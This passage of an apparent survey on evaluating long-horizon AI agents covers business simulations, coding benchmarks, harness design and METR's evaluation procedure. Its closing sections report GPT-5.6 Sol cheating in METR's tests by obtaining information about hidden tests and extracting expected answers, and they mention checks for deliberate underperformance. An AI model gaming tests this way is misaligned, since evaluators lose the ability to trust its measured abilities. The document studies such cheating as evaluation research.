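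The scripted baseline made no calls to a language model, yet it beat every agent. It fixed its prices, sold to one group of customers, spent a set amount each day on development and advertising, and adjusted capacity to demand. It had two unfair advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the script on the same seed and kept the best, and the script read the most effective advertising channel from a table that the agents couldn't see. Still, the benchmark's designers wanted to test adaptation to a changing market, and a policy that barely adapts can earn more than any of the agents, so knowing which customers to pursue and how to reach them may be most of the problem.

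The other point of comparison, an upper bound of about $2.2 billion, is much weaker. The estimate assumes that the company attracts and keeps all 26 customer groups, and is then roughly halved to allow for friction. The best run reached 0.6% of this bound, but nobody has shown that any strategy could get close to it.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and found that no agent they tested finished above $1 million. They take this as evidence that models are weak even at short-term goals. It could equally mean that 50 days is too short for the investments to pay off, since even Fable 5's best run was far below $1 million on day 30. Tests with real money can also be too short. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, but few new businesses are profitable after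 three days.

The fixed end date also affects behaviour. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. The score counts only cash, so on day 500 a company with no customers scores the same as one with thousands if they hold the same cash. Running down the business near the end can be optimal under this rule, though it would be bad for an owner who planned to keep the company.

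Chen and colleagues closed one loophole with CEO-Bench. In Vending-Bench, they point out, a language model plays the suppliers, so an agent can gain from promises that no real supplier would accept. Explicit rules determine almost everything in CEO-Bench, including whether a customer subscribes. An agent can't get better terms from these rules by negotiating, although it might still find a flaw in them.

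### Few runs and skewed money

Long simulations are expensive. One year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so researchers usually run each model only a few times. This makes the results uncertain, especially bankruptcy rates. A model that goes bankrupt in a third of its runs has about a 30% chance, (2/3)³, of surviving all three runs in a set of three. Three survivals are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true bankruptcy rate of up to 63%, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

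CEO-Bench adds to the problem by ranking models by their best run. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks a close second with $11.3 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those count as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Scoring only the best of three runs favours agents that take large risks. All three runs also used the same seed, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would do in a different market.

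Because profits compound, one lucky run can dominate an average. Suppose agent A ends four one-year runs with $2,000 each and a fifth with $40,000, while agent B ends all five with $8,000. A's ordinary average is $9,600, higher than B's $8,000. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, is about $3,600 for A and $8,000 for B. Vending-Bench 2's leaderboard can display either average. The geometric mean is a better guide for someone who owns one shop and can't afford a bad year, but a single balance of zero reduces it to zero. The safest practice is to publish every run, with the median and the number of bankruptcies.

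Small differences in rank mean little. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 scored $10,937 ± $1,181, so a few more runs could easily reverse their order.

### Earthborne Rangers: learning from one attempt to the next

A business simulation tests planning and learning together, since an agent that does well late in the run may have planned better at the start or learned from its mistakes along the way. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* separates the two by letting the agent start again. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It's obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised good strategies, and it needs little spatial reasoning. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has to discover the objectives, of which there are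 up to 21, for itself.

The agent plays the game ten times and can keep notes throughout. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the score is the better of the last two. The agent can therefore use a whole practice playthrough to test a strange deck of cards without lowering its score, and can apply what it learned in later playthroughs if it writes it down.

A good final score could still come from an agent that was good from the start. Epoch AI therefore tests the same model again with only two playthroughs, both scored, and tells it to do as well as it can immediately. The learning gain is

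L = S₁₀ − S₂,

where S₁₀ is the score from the ten-playthrough run and S₂ the score from the short one. For example, a model that scores 14 in both plays well but has learned nothing useful from practice. A model that goes from 8 to 13 has learned a great deal, even though it finishes lower. Both scores are the better of two playthroughs, so the advantage of having two chances should roughly cancel out.

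In July 2026, the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. This is some of the clearest evidence that agents have started to benefit from experience across long attempts, though it comes from one game and few runs.

Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, praised the game but thought the set-up made learning unnecessarily hard. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. The benchmark's results are therefore best read as a measure of what models learn with little help, and the models might well do better with a better harness.

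Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. The best reached all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the best. Learning gains are harder to compare because a person's memory can't be erased for a second test. Epoch AI instead subtracted each person's score on their first two playthroughs from their final score. Those first attempts didn't count towards the result, so people may not have tried as hard, which would make their gains look larger.

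GPT-6 Astra also found a card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, including tiredness and slow travel. Its score rose sharply, and in September Epoch AI banned the card. Tests suggested that the ban made little difference to several other models. The new rule probably makes the score a better measure of all-round play. But the card was allowed at the time, the best human player had relied on it too, and finding it was a real discovery about how the game works.

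## Building large programs over hundreds of steps

When an agent's product is a program, the program has to work on inputs the agent never tried, and somebody will have to change it later. An agent that runs a simulated company is judged only on its cash, so it can discard its scripts on the last day. Early choices matter in both settings. If an agent building a program starts with a poor way to store data, every feature it adds will depend on that choice, and correcting it late may mean rewriting most of them.

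### From single functions to terminal work

Early tests of code-writing models required one short function at a time, which left almost nothing to plan. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real software projects instead. Each of its 2,294 problems gives the agent all of a project's files (its repository) and a bug report or feature request from the project's history. The agent edits the code and succeeds if the result passes the tests that accompanied the real fix. The right change may be only a few lines long, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make it. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset, by June 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish strong models.

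Terminal-Bench, which Stanford and the Laude Institute started in May 2025, covers a wider range of work. The agent gets a command line and a task, such as repairing a program, training a model, designing a chip or writing a formal proof. The developers keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 33.8% in version 3.0, where GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%.

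Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 terminal tasks, which its developers chose for their difficulty. The best agents now complete roughly two-thirds of them. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. One task is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so first and third place are only about two tasks apart.

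### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, used the same format for 46 tasks that take hundreds of steps. Only some of them involve building software:

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reverse engineering | 7 | Rebuild three Python libraries from outlines, with no tests supplied |
| Systems, performance and security | 5 | Build a search service and keep improving its speed and accuracy |
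| Research reproduction and machine learning | 5 | Reproduce a data-compression experiment from a paper |
| Scientific computing | 6 | Speed up a gravity simulation while keeping its results correct |
| Earth, climate and energy | 6 | Repair a program that detects heatwaves and droughts |
| Images, audio and documents | 6 | Repair a program that maps floods from satellite images |
| Professional work | 4 | Answer questions on four legal matters from about 600 documents |
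| Games | 4 | Survive as long as possible against a very strong chess engine |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | Solve a series of increasingly hard Sokoban puzzles |

Many tasks start from a project that the researchers broke on purpose. The checks the agent can see cover file formats and a few easy examples, but most of the reward depends on hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. A program that handles only the visible examples therefore scores badly.

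The grader divides each task into K subgoals. It gives subgoal k a score rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and the task's reward is the weighted average

R = Σₖ wₖrₖ / Σₖ wₖ.

Some subgoals are pass or fail, such as whether a service responds. Others are scored by how close the result is to a target number, or by the share of game levels completed. Subgoals have equal weight by default, but the researchers gave the final goal more weight where they thought it necessary. A task counts as resolved if R is at least 0.95.

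The team tested 17 models, nearly all in the same harness, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. An average run took 239 episodes (rounds of the agent loop), 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes, and cost an estimated $10.79. Hy3 raises the average time because it is listed at 176 minutes per task, which should have been impossible under the limit. The other 16 models average 83 minutes.

Grok 4.5 did best, resolving 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 resolved seven each, and no other model resolved more than three. The average across all models was 6.4%. If only a perfect score counts, Grok's rate falls to 19.6% and the average to 3.2%, and ten models have no successes.

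Many of the failed runs still made some progress. Of the 782 runs, 50 succeeded by scoring at least 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Li and colleagues define a near-miss as a score from 0.75 up to 0.95, and there were 90 of these, almost twice as many as successes.

Software was one of the easier parts of the benchmark. The models' average reward was at least 0.5 on 5 of the 12 tasks in the first two groups of the table, compared with 3 of the other 34 tasks. Those five include debugging a processor design and writing a bot for a strategy game. In both, the agent can test whether its last change helped, though this is also true of some tasks on which agents did badly.

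### How much the time limit explains

Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs, and in 518 of them (78%) the agent was still working when time ran out. However, 50 of the 782 runs succeeded, which should leave 732 failures. Depending on how the 72 missing runs ended, the true share of failed runs that ran out of time could be between 71% and 81%.

Timed-out runs earned an average reward of between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, which suggests that most weren't minutes away from finishing. But the grader checks only the final files, so a program halfway through a rewrite can fail every check even if another hour would have completed it. Running the same tasks with a longer limit would be a much better test. The researchers also adjusted the tasks' difficulty by repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same 90-minute limit, so the time pressure comes partly from how the tasks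 were chosen.

Other benchmarks suggest that the 90-minute limit is only part of the explanation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and frontier models rarely run out of time, yet even the best fail about a third of the tasks. But in a test described below, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild one large program, and a 90-minute limit would have stopped it about a tenth of the way through. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench scores are therefore best read as measuring what an agent gets done in 90 minutes.

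Which model looks better also depends on the benchmark. Grok 4.5 resolved almost twice as many of these tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 17.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with Sol's 34.4%. The tasks and the harnesses were different, and either could account for the reversal. Speed doesn't obviously explain it, since both models took about 200 episodes and a little over 70 minutes per task on the longer benchmark.

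In another 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before reaching the 0.95 threshold. In 14 of these, it had earned a reward of at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues take such cases as evidence that agents overestimate how much they have finished. But since the seven models stopped at nearly the same point, it's also possible that the instructions didn't make the remaining requirement clear.

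### One unfinished project, two scores

Suppose a shop owner commissions bookkeeping software, and agent A runs out of time. The grader has four subgoals:

| Subgoal | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import bank records | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Record sales and refunds | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calculate sales tax | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Produce correct year-end accounts | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

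The reward is 4.40 / 5 = 0.88. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same project gets 0, exactly what an empty folder would get. Now give agents A and B this project and three more:

| Agent | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Completed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0% | 0.86 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.40 |

B completes more projects, but A has a much higher average reward. An owner who can't program should probably prefer B, which delivers one working program. A company with its own programmers might prefer A and finish the work itself. But a reward of 0.88 doesn't mean that 12% of the work remains. If the year-end accounts are wrong because the program stores refunds without their dates, the repair could take longer than all the work so far.

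All-or-nothing scores can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a program has 40 commands and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole program 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. At 99% per command, it completes the program 67% of the time, although a score based on the share of correct commands would rise by only four points.

The completion rate also depends on the threshold. Kimi K2.6 completed no tasks on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench but had five near-misses, including one at 0.94, so lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 would have given it at least one completion. It's sensible to publish both the completion rate and the average reward.

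### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without its source

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses all-or-nothing scoring on much larger projects. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI describes the procedure:

1. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access.
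2. It runs the original on any inputs it likes and studies the output.
3. It designs its own version and writes it in an assigned programming language, using a shell and a text editor. The harness compacts the history when necessary.
4. It can score its code against the visible tests as often as it wants.
5. When the agent has finished, the harness moves its code to a separate sandbox, without the original program, and runs the full set of tests.

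Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average about 34% of them are hidden from the agent. Without hidden tests, the agent could pass by writing a program that looks up the expected answers in a table. The new program must reproduce the original's output exactly, including error messages, and the task counts as unsolved if even one test fails.

Step 2 resembles the experiments that agents ran to learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3, and the agent can likewise record inputs and results. But here it can repeat an experiment on the original program as often as it likes, and the code it writes to reproduce the results is the finished product. It also has to work out a structure for the entire program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece.

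Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the MirrorCode benchmark in June, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%. GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as a unique-identifier generator. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

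The best-known success is gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a person working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure concerned an obscure command for editing dates, and few users would notice it, but gotree still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

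Across all runs in the MirrorCode paper (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a program that authenticates email.

Accounts of the largest programs conflict. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the benchmark's Large group, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple. Both could be true if pkl isn't in the Large group, or if "rebuilt" includes near-perfect versions, as it does for gotree. The results are strong evidence that agents can complete programs the size of gotree, apart from rare edge cases, and weaker evidence that they can complete programs several times larger. Because the tested models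 predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, the results set a lower limit on what agents can do now.

The current leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks. It leaves out the small programs, and agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. Leaderboard scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 56% from June.

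MirrorCode's generous budgets are one of its main strengths. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks stop after $1 to $10 of computing, even on work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Successes may partly reflect memorisation, because the target programs are mostly open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models solved some programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did. This is decent evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation for the successes, though it doesn't rule out that it helped.

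A project that divides neatly into parts can still be hard, because the agent has to get every part exactly right. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's announcement argues that most of the programs are collections of small, standard functions and need little overall design, which seems fair for a toolkit with 40 separate commands. But ruff, the hardest program of all, also consists largely of separate rules.

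Results also depend heavily on which programs a benchmark includes and what help it gives agents. Mercor's *ProgramBench* also has agents rebuild programs from a working copy and documentation, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The highest score on its leaderboard is 4.3%.

### What passing the tests leaves out

A MirrorCode agent can settle any question about what the software should do by running the original program. Most clients can't supply a specification that good. They describe part of what they want and assume the rest. Tests then cover some of what they described, and nobody reads the code to see whether another programmer could work on it.

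Suppose the bookkeeping program contains these two functions:

```python
def invoice_total(net):
    return round(net * 1.20, 2)

def refund_total(net):
    return round(net * 1.20, 2)
```

Both pass their tests while sales tax is 20%. The design is poor because the rate appears in two places, and in a large program it might appear in fifty. When the tax changes, someone has to find every copy. The owner also needs refunds on old sales to use the rate from the day of the sale, but never wrote this down. Replacing both numbers with a single shared setting would fix the duplication but still get those refunds wrong. The function needs the date of the sale, so the program must have stored it.

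MirrorCode provides only indirect evidence about this kind of quality. An agent that works for days has to keep extending its own code, and a very tangled design would probably slow it down. But a program that nobody else could understand would still get full marks if its output matched.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure quality directly. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, and it recruited more than 20 experienced open-source developers to write tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The aim is to judge whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, meaning accept it into the project. The criteria cover correct behaviour and design, and agents have to work out many of the requirements from the existing code. For example:

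- The request describes a bug in one part of the program, and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A good solution fixes both.
- The project already has a function that does what the agent needs. The agent should use it and not write another.
- The agent's own tests should be able to catch a real bug. A test that would pass whatever the code did is worthless.

The scoring combines the two methods from the bookkeeping example. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets 0. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Because solutions can earn partial credit, Opus's score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its changes.

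All eight models that Cognition compares did worse on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, and the gap between the best and worst of them grew from 11 to 28 percentage points. Version 2.0 has stricter criteria, with more emphasis on thoroughness, but the drop can't be attributed to unwritten requirements alone because the tasks are also larger. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

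Human code doesn't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the accepted version missed. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in the project's own code. A score below 100% therefore doesn't show that an agent is worse than a good human contributor.

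Unwritten rules are likely to be a bigger obstacle in private company software, because a model can't have learned that software's conventions from public code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on such software, and the best agent resolved 38.8% of the tasks.

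## Choosing the agent's tools, memory and budget, and catching cheating

On ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's harnesses and 99.95% in the other. A result that names only the model is incomplete, because the score also depends on the harness and the budget, which can matter more than the choice between two leading models.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call harness engineering "often the binding constraint" on how long a task an agent can complete. But they also list measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute to performance as an open problem. Their claim rests on individual comparisons, whose results vary widely depending on which part of the harness changes.

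### What the agent can do and remember

Tools determine what the agent can find out and how much it can do in one step. A sensible default is to supply whatever the agent would have in real use and remove anything that gives away the answer. MirrorCode, for instance, blocks internet access because most of the original programs are open source. More tools aren't always better. GPT-6 Luna had trouble finding the right ones on PlanBench-XL.

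A planning prompt tells the model to write a plan, split up the work or check the result before it stops. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but it can do harm. For example, the instruction in YC-Bench's prompt to run several tasks at once contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.6's overloading. Publishing the full prompt with the results lets readers spot such problems.

The next choice is how much of its own history the model sees. It might get everything, the last 20 turns, or only the notes it saved. The harness may also discard the model's reasoning between calls, and then the model can see that it pressed UP on turn 12 but not which hypothesis it was testing. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ both in this and in compaction, so Astra's jump can't be attributed to either difference alone.

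Compaction makes room in the context but can drop details the agent still needs. Suppose a shop owner's first message tells the agent not to delete any original bank records. Three hundred steps later, a summary records that the import is finished but omits the prohibition. The risk grows with each compaction. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries. A well-designed harness therefore always keeps the original request word for word.

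External notes, usually files, avoid this problem because they aren't summarised. They suit details that have to stay exact, such as a file path or an account number, but the agent has to reread the notes at the right moment. A tester needs to decide whether to keep the notes between attempts. If they are kept, the second attempt measures learning as well as skill, and the attempts are no longer independent.

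Subagents also keep clutter out of the main context, because only their short answers return to it. Several can work in parallel, but each has only the information in its instructions, and each uses tokens. A budget that counts only the main agent's tokens would miss most of the tokens used in a case like Karten and colleagues' week-long Factorio run, with its hundreds of subagents.

Limits on tokens and time can decide a result by themselves, as the 90-minute limit on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench probably did for some runs. A limit is reasonable if it matches a real constraint, such as what a customer would pay. To measure what the model can do at all, the tester should raise the limit until results stop improving, and publish the cost.

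### Context folding

Ordinary compaction starts when the history gets too long, which may be in the middle of a delicate repair. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) lets the agent choose what to compress and when:

1. The agent reaches a self-contained subtask, such as finding out why a test fails, and opens a branch for it.
2. It works in the branch with its usual tools. It can still see the history from before the branch.
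3. When it has finished, it closes the branch and writes a short result, for example that the date parser rejects two-digit years.
4. The harness removes the branch's steps from the context and leaves the result.
5. The agent carries on from the point where it branched off.

Suppose the main history is 20,000 tokens long and the agent opens five branches, each using 60,000 tokens and returning a 500-token result. Without folding, the history would grow to 320,000 tokens. With folding, it would end at 22,500 and never exceed about 82,500. Subagents would save a similar amount, but they would start without the main history.

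On coding and research tasks, folding agents matched or beat baselines with larger context windows, and they were more efficient and stable than agents that relied on summaries. But the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning to fold, so the result reflects both the training and the harness. It is weak evidence that adding the same two commands to a model without that training would help as much.

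*FoldAct* (2025) explains why the training is difficult. Unlike most actions, which change the environment, a summary changes what the agent will see from then on, so a careless summary at step 40 may do no damage until step 200. Summaries also make up a small share of the text the model produces, so they receive little of the training signal even though later steps depend on them. Because each turn may start from a different compressed history, the trainer has to process one run as many separate segments, which takes more computation.

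### OneDayAgent, step by step

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, combine most of these devices in one harness for everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then editing a presentation. It works like this:

1. A planner splits the request into an ordered list of up to six subtasks. The harness keeps the original request.
2. The agent works through each subtask in a ReAct loop, with tools for the web, academic search, Python, files and images.
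3. The harness shortens bulky observations as they arrive. Search results become snippets, and a long web page becomes a summary plus its opening text.
4. If the history reaches 90% of the context budget, a model summarises the older rounds. The system prompt, the original task and the latest rounds stay as they were. Close to the hard limit, a fixed rule deletes low-value history instead.
5. At the end of a subtask, the agent submits a short answer and a list of the files it made. Later subtasks receive these, without the steps that led to them.
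6. A synthesis stage combines the answers and files into one deliverable.
7. A verifier compares the deliverable with the original request and describes any defect. A repair stage fixes that defect without repeating the whole job, and the verifier checks again.

Step 5 resembles folding, except that the planner draws the boundaries before the work starts.

In one example, a user asks the agent to revise a slide deck about the language of flowers using Wikipedia, add a new image, delete one slide and write a new conclusion. The research subtask succeeds, but the editing subtask crashes with a file error. The synthesis stage reports the failure, the verifier detects that the presentation is missing, and the repair stage creates one from the material already collected. Without the check, the user might have received a confident message but no presentation.

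Zheng and colleagues tested the design on AgentIF-OneDay, a set of 104 everyday tasks that a language model grades against 767 specific criteria. They held the model fixed, using GLM-5.2 throughout, and switched off the planner, the verifier or both:

| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Perfect tasks | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 52 | 9 |
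| Planner only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 54 | 3 |
| Verifier only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 58 | 5 |

The verifier looks like the better use of time. It raises the score as much as the planner does and adds about two minutes per task, while the full version scores five points higher than the plain one but takes nearly twice as long. But these gains are small for a test of this size. The full version's lead over the verifier alone equals less than two tasks out of 104, and the verifier-only version scored higher than the full one on 17 tasks.

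The gain from the verifier is also suspiciously large. In that version, the harness sent only about four tasks for repair, yet the score rose by the equivalent of three and a half tasks. Repair could explain this only if nearly all of those four went from almost no marks to almost full marks. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the gain.

The verifier isn't strict, either. In the full version, it passed 95 deliverables on its first check, but the grader gave full marks to only 58 in total, so at least 37 of the 95 had faults that the verifier missed or tolerated. This fits a finding reported in Chen and colleagues' survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless something external grounds the correction. A verifier that rereads the request and the output has much less of this grounding than one that runs tests, though it can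 notice a missing file.

Memory was on in all four versions, because without it the context overflowed or the agent lost its place and couldn't finish. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the effect of memory, the component that mattered most. The agent compacted its context in 35 of the 104 tasks, and tasks with more rounds of compaction didn't score noticeably worse. This weakly suggests that compaction didn't hurt performance, but nobody ran the same tasks with a context large enough to make it unnecessary.

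Changing the model affected scores more than changing the modules. In the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.743 and the other three models scored between 0.613 and 0.708. The range across all four models is about four times the range across the versions in the table. The models also used the harness differently. Gemini took 21 minutes per task and GLM-5.2 took 54, while Qwen3.6-27B needed repair on 57% of tasks.

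Changing the grading model shifted the score by almost exactly as much as adding a planner or a verifier did. The official grader was no longer available, so Zheng and colleagues used a newer one, which scored the same run 3.1 points lower.

### Do better models need less help?

OneDayAgent's experiment can't answer this, since it varied the modules with only one model. METR has a comparison across several models. When it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the resulting time horizons, meaning the human time of tasks on which METR predicts a 50% success rate:

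| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | –35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | –17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | –7% |

When METR compared each model's scores in the two harnesses task by task, only GPT-4o's and o3's differed significantly. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. Sonnet 4.5's horizon differed by a third between the harnesses, but this may be noise because the uncertainty was so wide (71 to 437 minutes in Inspect). On METR's enlarged set of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in one harness and 119 in the other. Both harnesses are general-purpose, so the comparison provides little evidence about harnesses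 designed for a particular kind of task.

ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence that elaborate harnesses lose their advantage. In July, Lehmann and colleagues' best version of Tycho scored about nine points higher than their version without a world model, but the gap had almost vanished with newer models in November. Some convergence was inevitable because no score can rise much above 100, and harder games might separate the versions again.

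Keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its history still helped GPT-6 Astra greatly. Over time, models will most likely need less help deciding what to do but will still need a record of what they have done. A model can learn to plan or check its work, but it can't use information that the harness has thrown away. The evidence is a handful of comparisons on very different tasks, and nobody has run a planned series of tests of several generations of models with the same set of harnesses.

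### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, then over k runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and P(every run succeeds) = pᵏ.

Benchmarks usually label the first of these pass@k. With eight runs, the two rules produce very different pictures of the same agent:

| Chance per run | At least one success | Eight successes |
|---|---|---|
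| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 66% |

An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt scores well on pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts, but it would succeed on all eight only about once in 390,000 sets. Pass@8 suits someone searching for a faster algorithm, who needs one success and can discard the failures. Someone who has an agent pay suppliers every week needs every attempt to succeed.

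Relying on pass@8 also requires a way to pick out the successful run. A test suite or plan validator can often do this, but for a market report, a person would have to read all eight versions. An agent that sends emails or spends money can't undo its failed attempts.

When a reliable check exists and failures do no harm, retrying a weaker agent can cost less than using a stronger one. An agent that stops at its first success needs 1/p runs on average, where p is its success rate per run. At $2 a run and a 20% success rate, a success costs $10 on average. A stronger agent at $12 a run and a 90% success rate costs $13.33 per success.

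The formulas apply to a single task, and applying them to an average over many tasks can give very inaccurate results. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, its average would be 50%, and the table would predict at least one success in eight attempts on 99.6% of the tasks. The real figure would be about 67%, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. It would succeed in all eight attempts on about 33% of tasks, rather than 0.4%. Calculating either figure requires the results for each task, not just the average.

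### How METR runs an evaluation

METR's procedure for measuring time horizons deals with most of these choices in a fixed order:

1. METR connects the new model and looks at how it behaves.
2. On a small development set of tasks, it chooses a harness, such as ReAct, Codex or Claude Code, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. A model might, for example, keep getting the format of a tool call wrong.
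3. It moves to a separate and larger test set and starts six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, with limits on tokens and time.
4. It repairs broken tasks or infrastructure and restarts runs where necessary.
5. It checks whether the model had enough tokens.
6. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain cheating, and staff flag others by hand.
7. Several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores before the final analysis.

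The runs could finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Separating the development set from the test set matters most when the harness is adjustable. If METR rewrote its prompts until the test scores went up, it would be fitting the agent to those particular tasks, and the scores would overstate how well the agent does on new ones. With separate sets, however, a problem that doesn't appear in the small development set can go unnoticed until the main runs.

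Reviewers can learn more about a model's behavior when they can read its reasoning as well as its actions. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for this procedure to measure it. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its rules. Among other things, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and extracted an expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness.

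The measured horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Its tasks are also too short to measure the larger ones, and it calls anything above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

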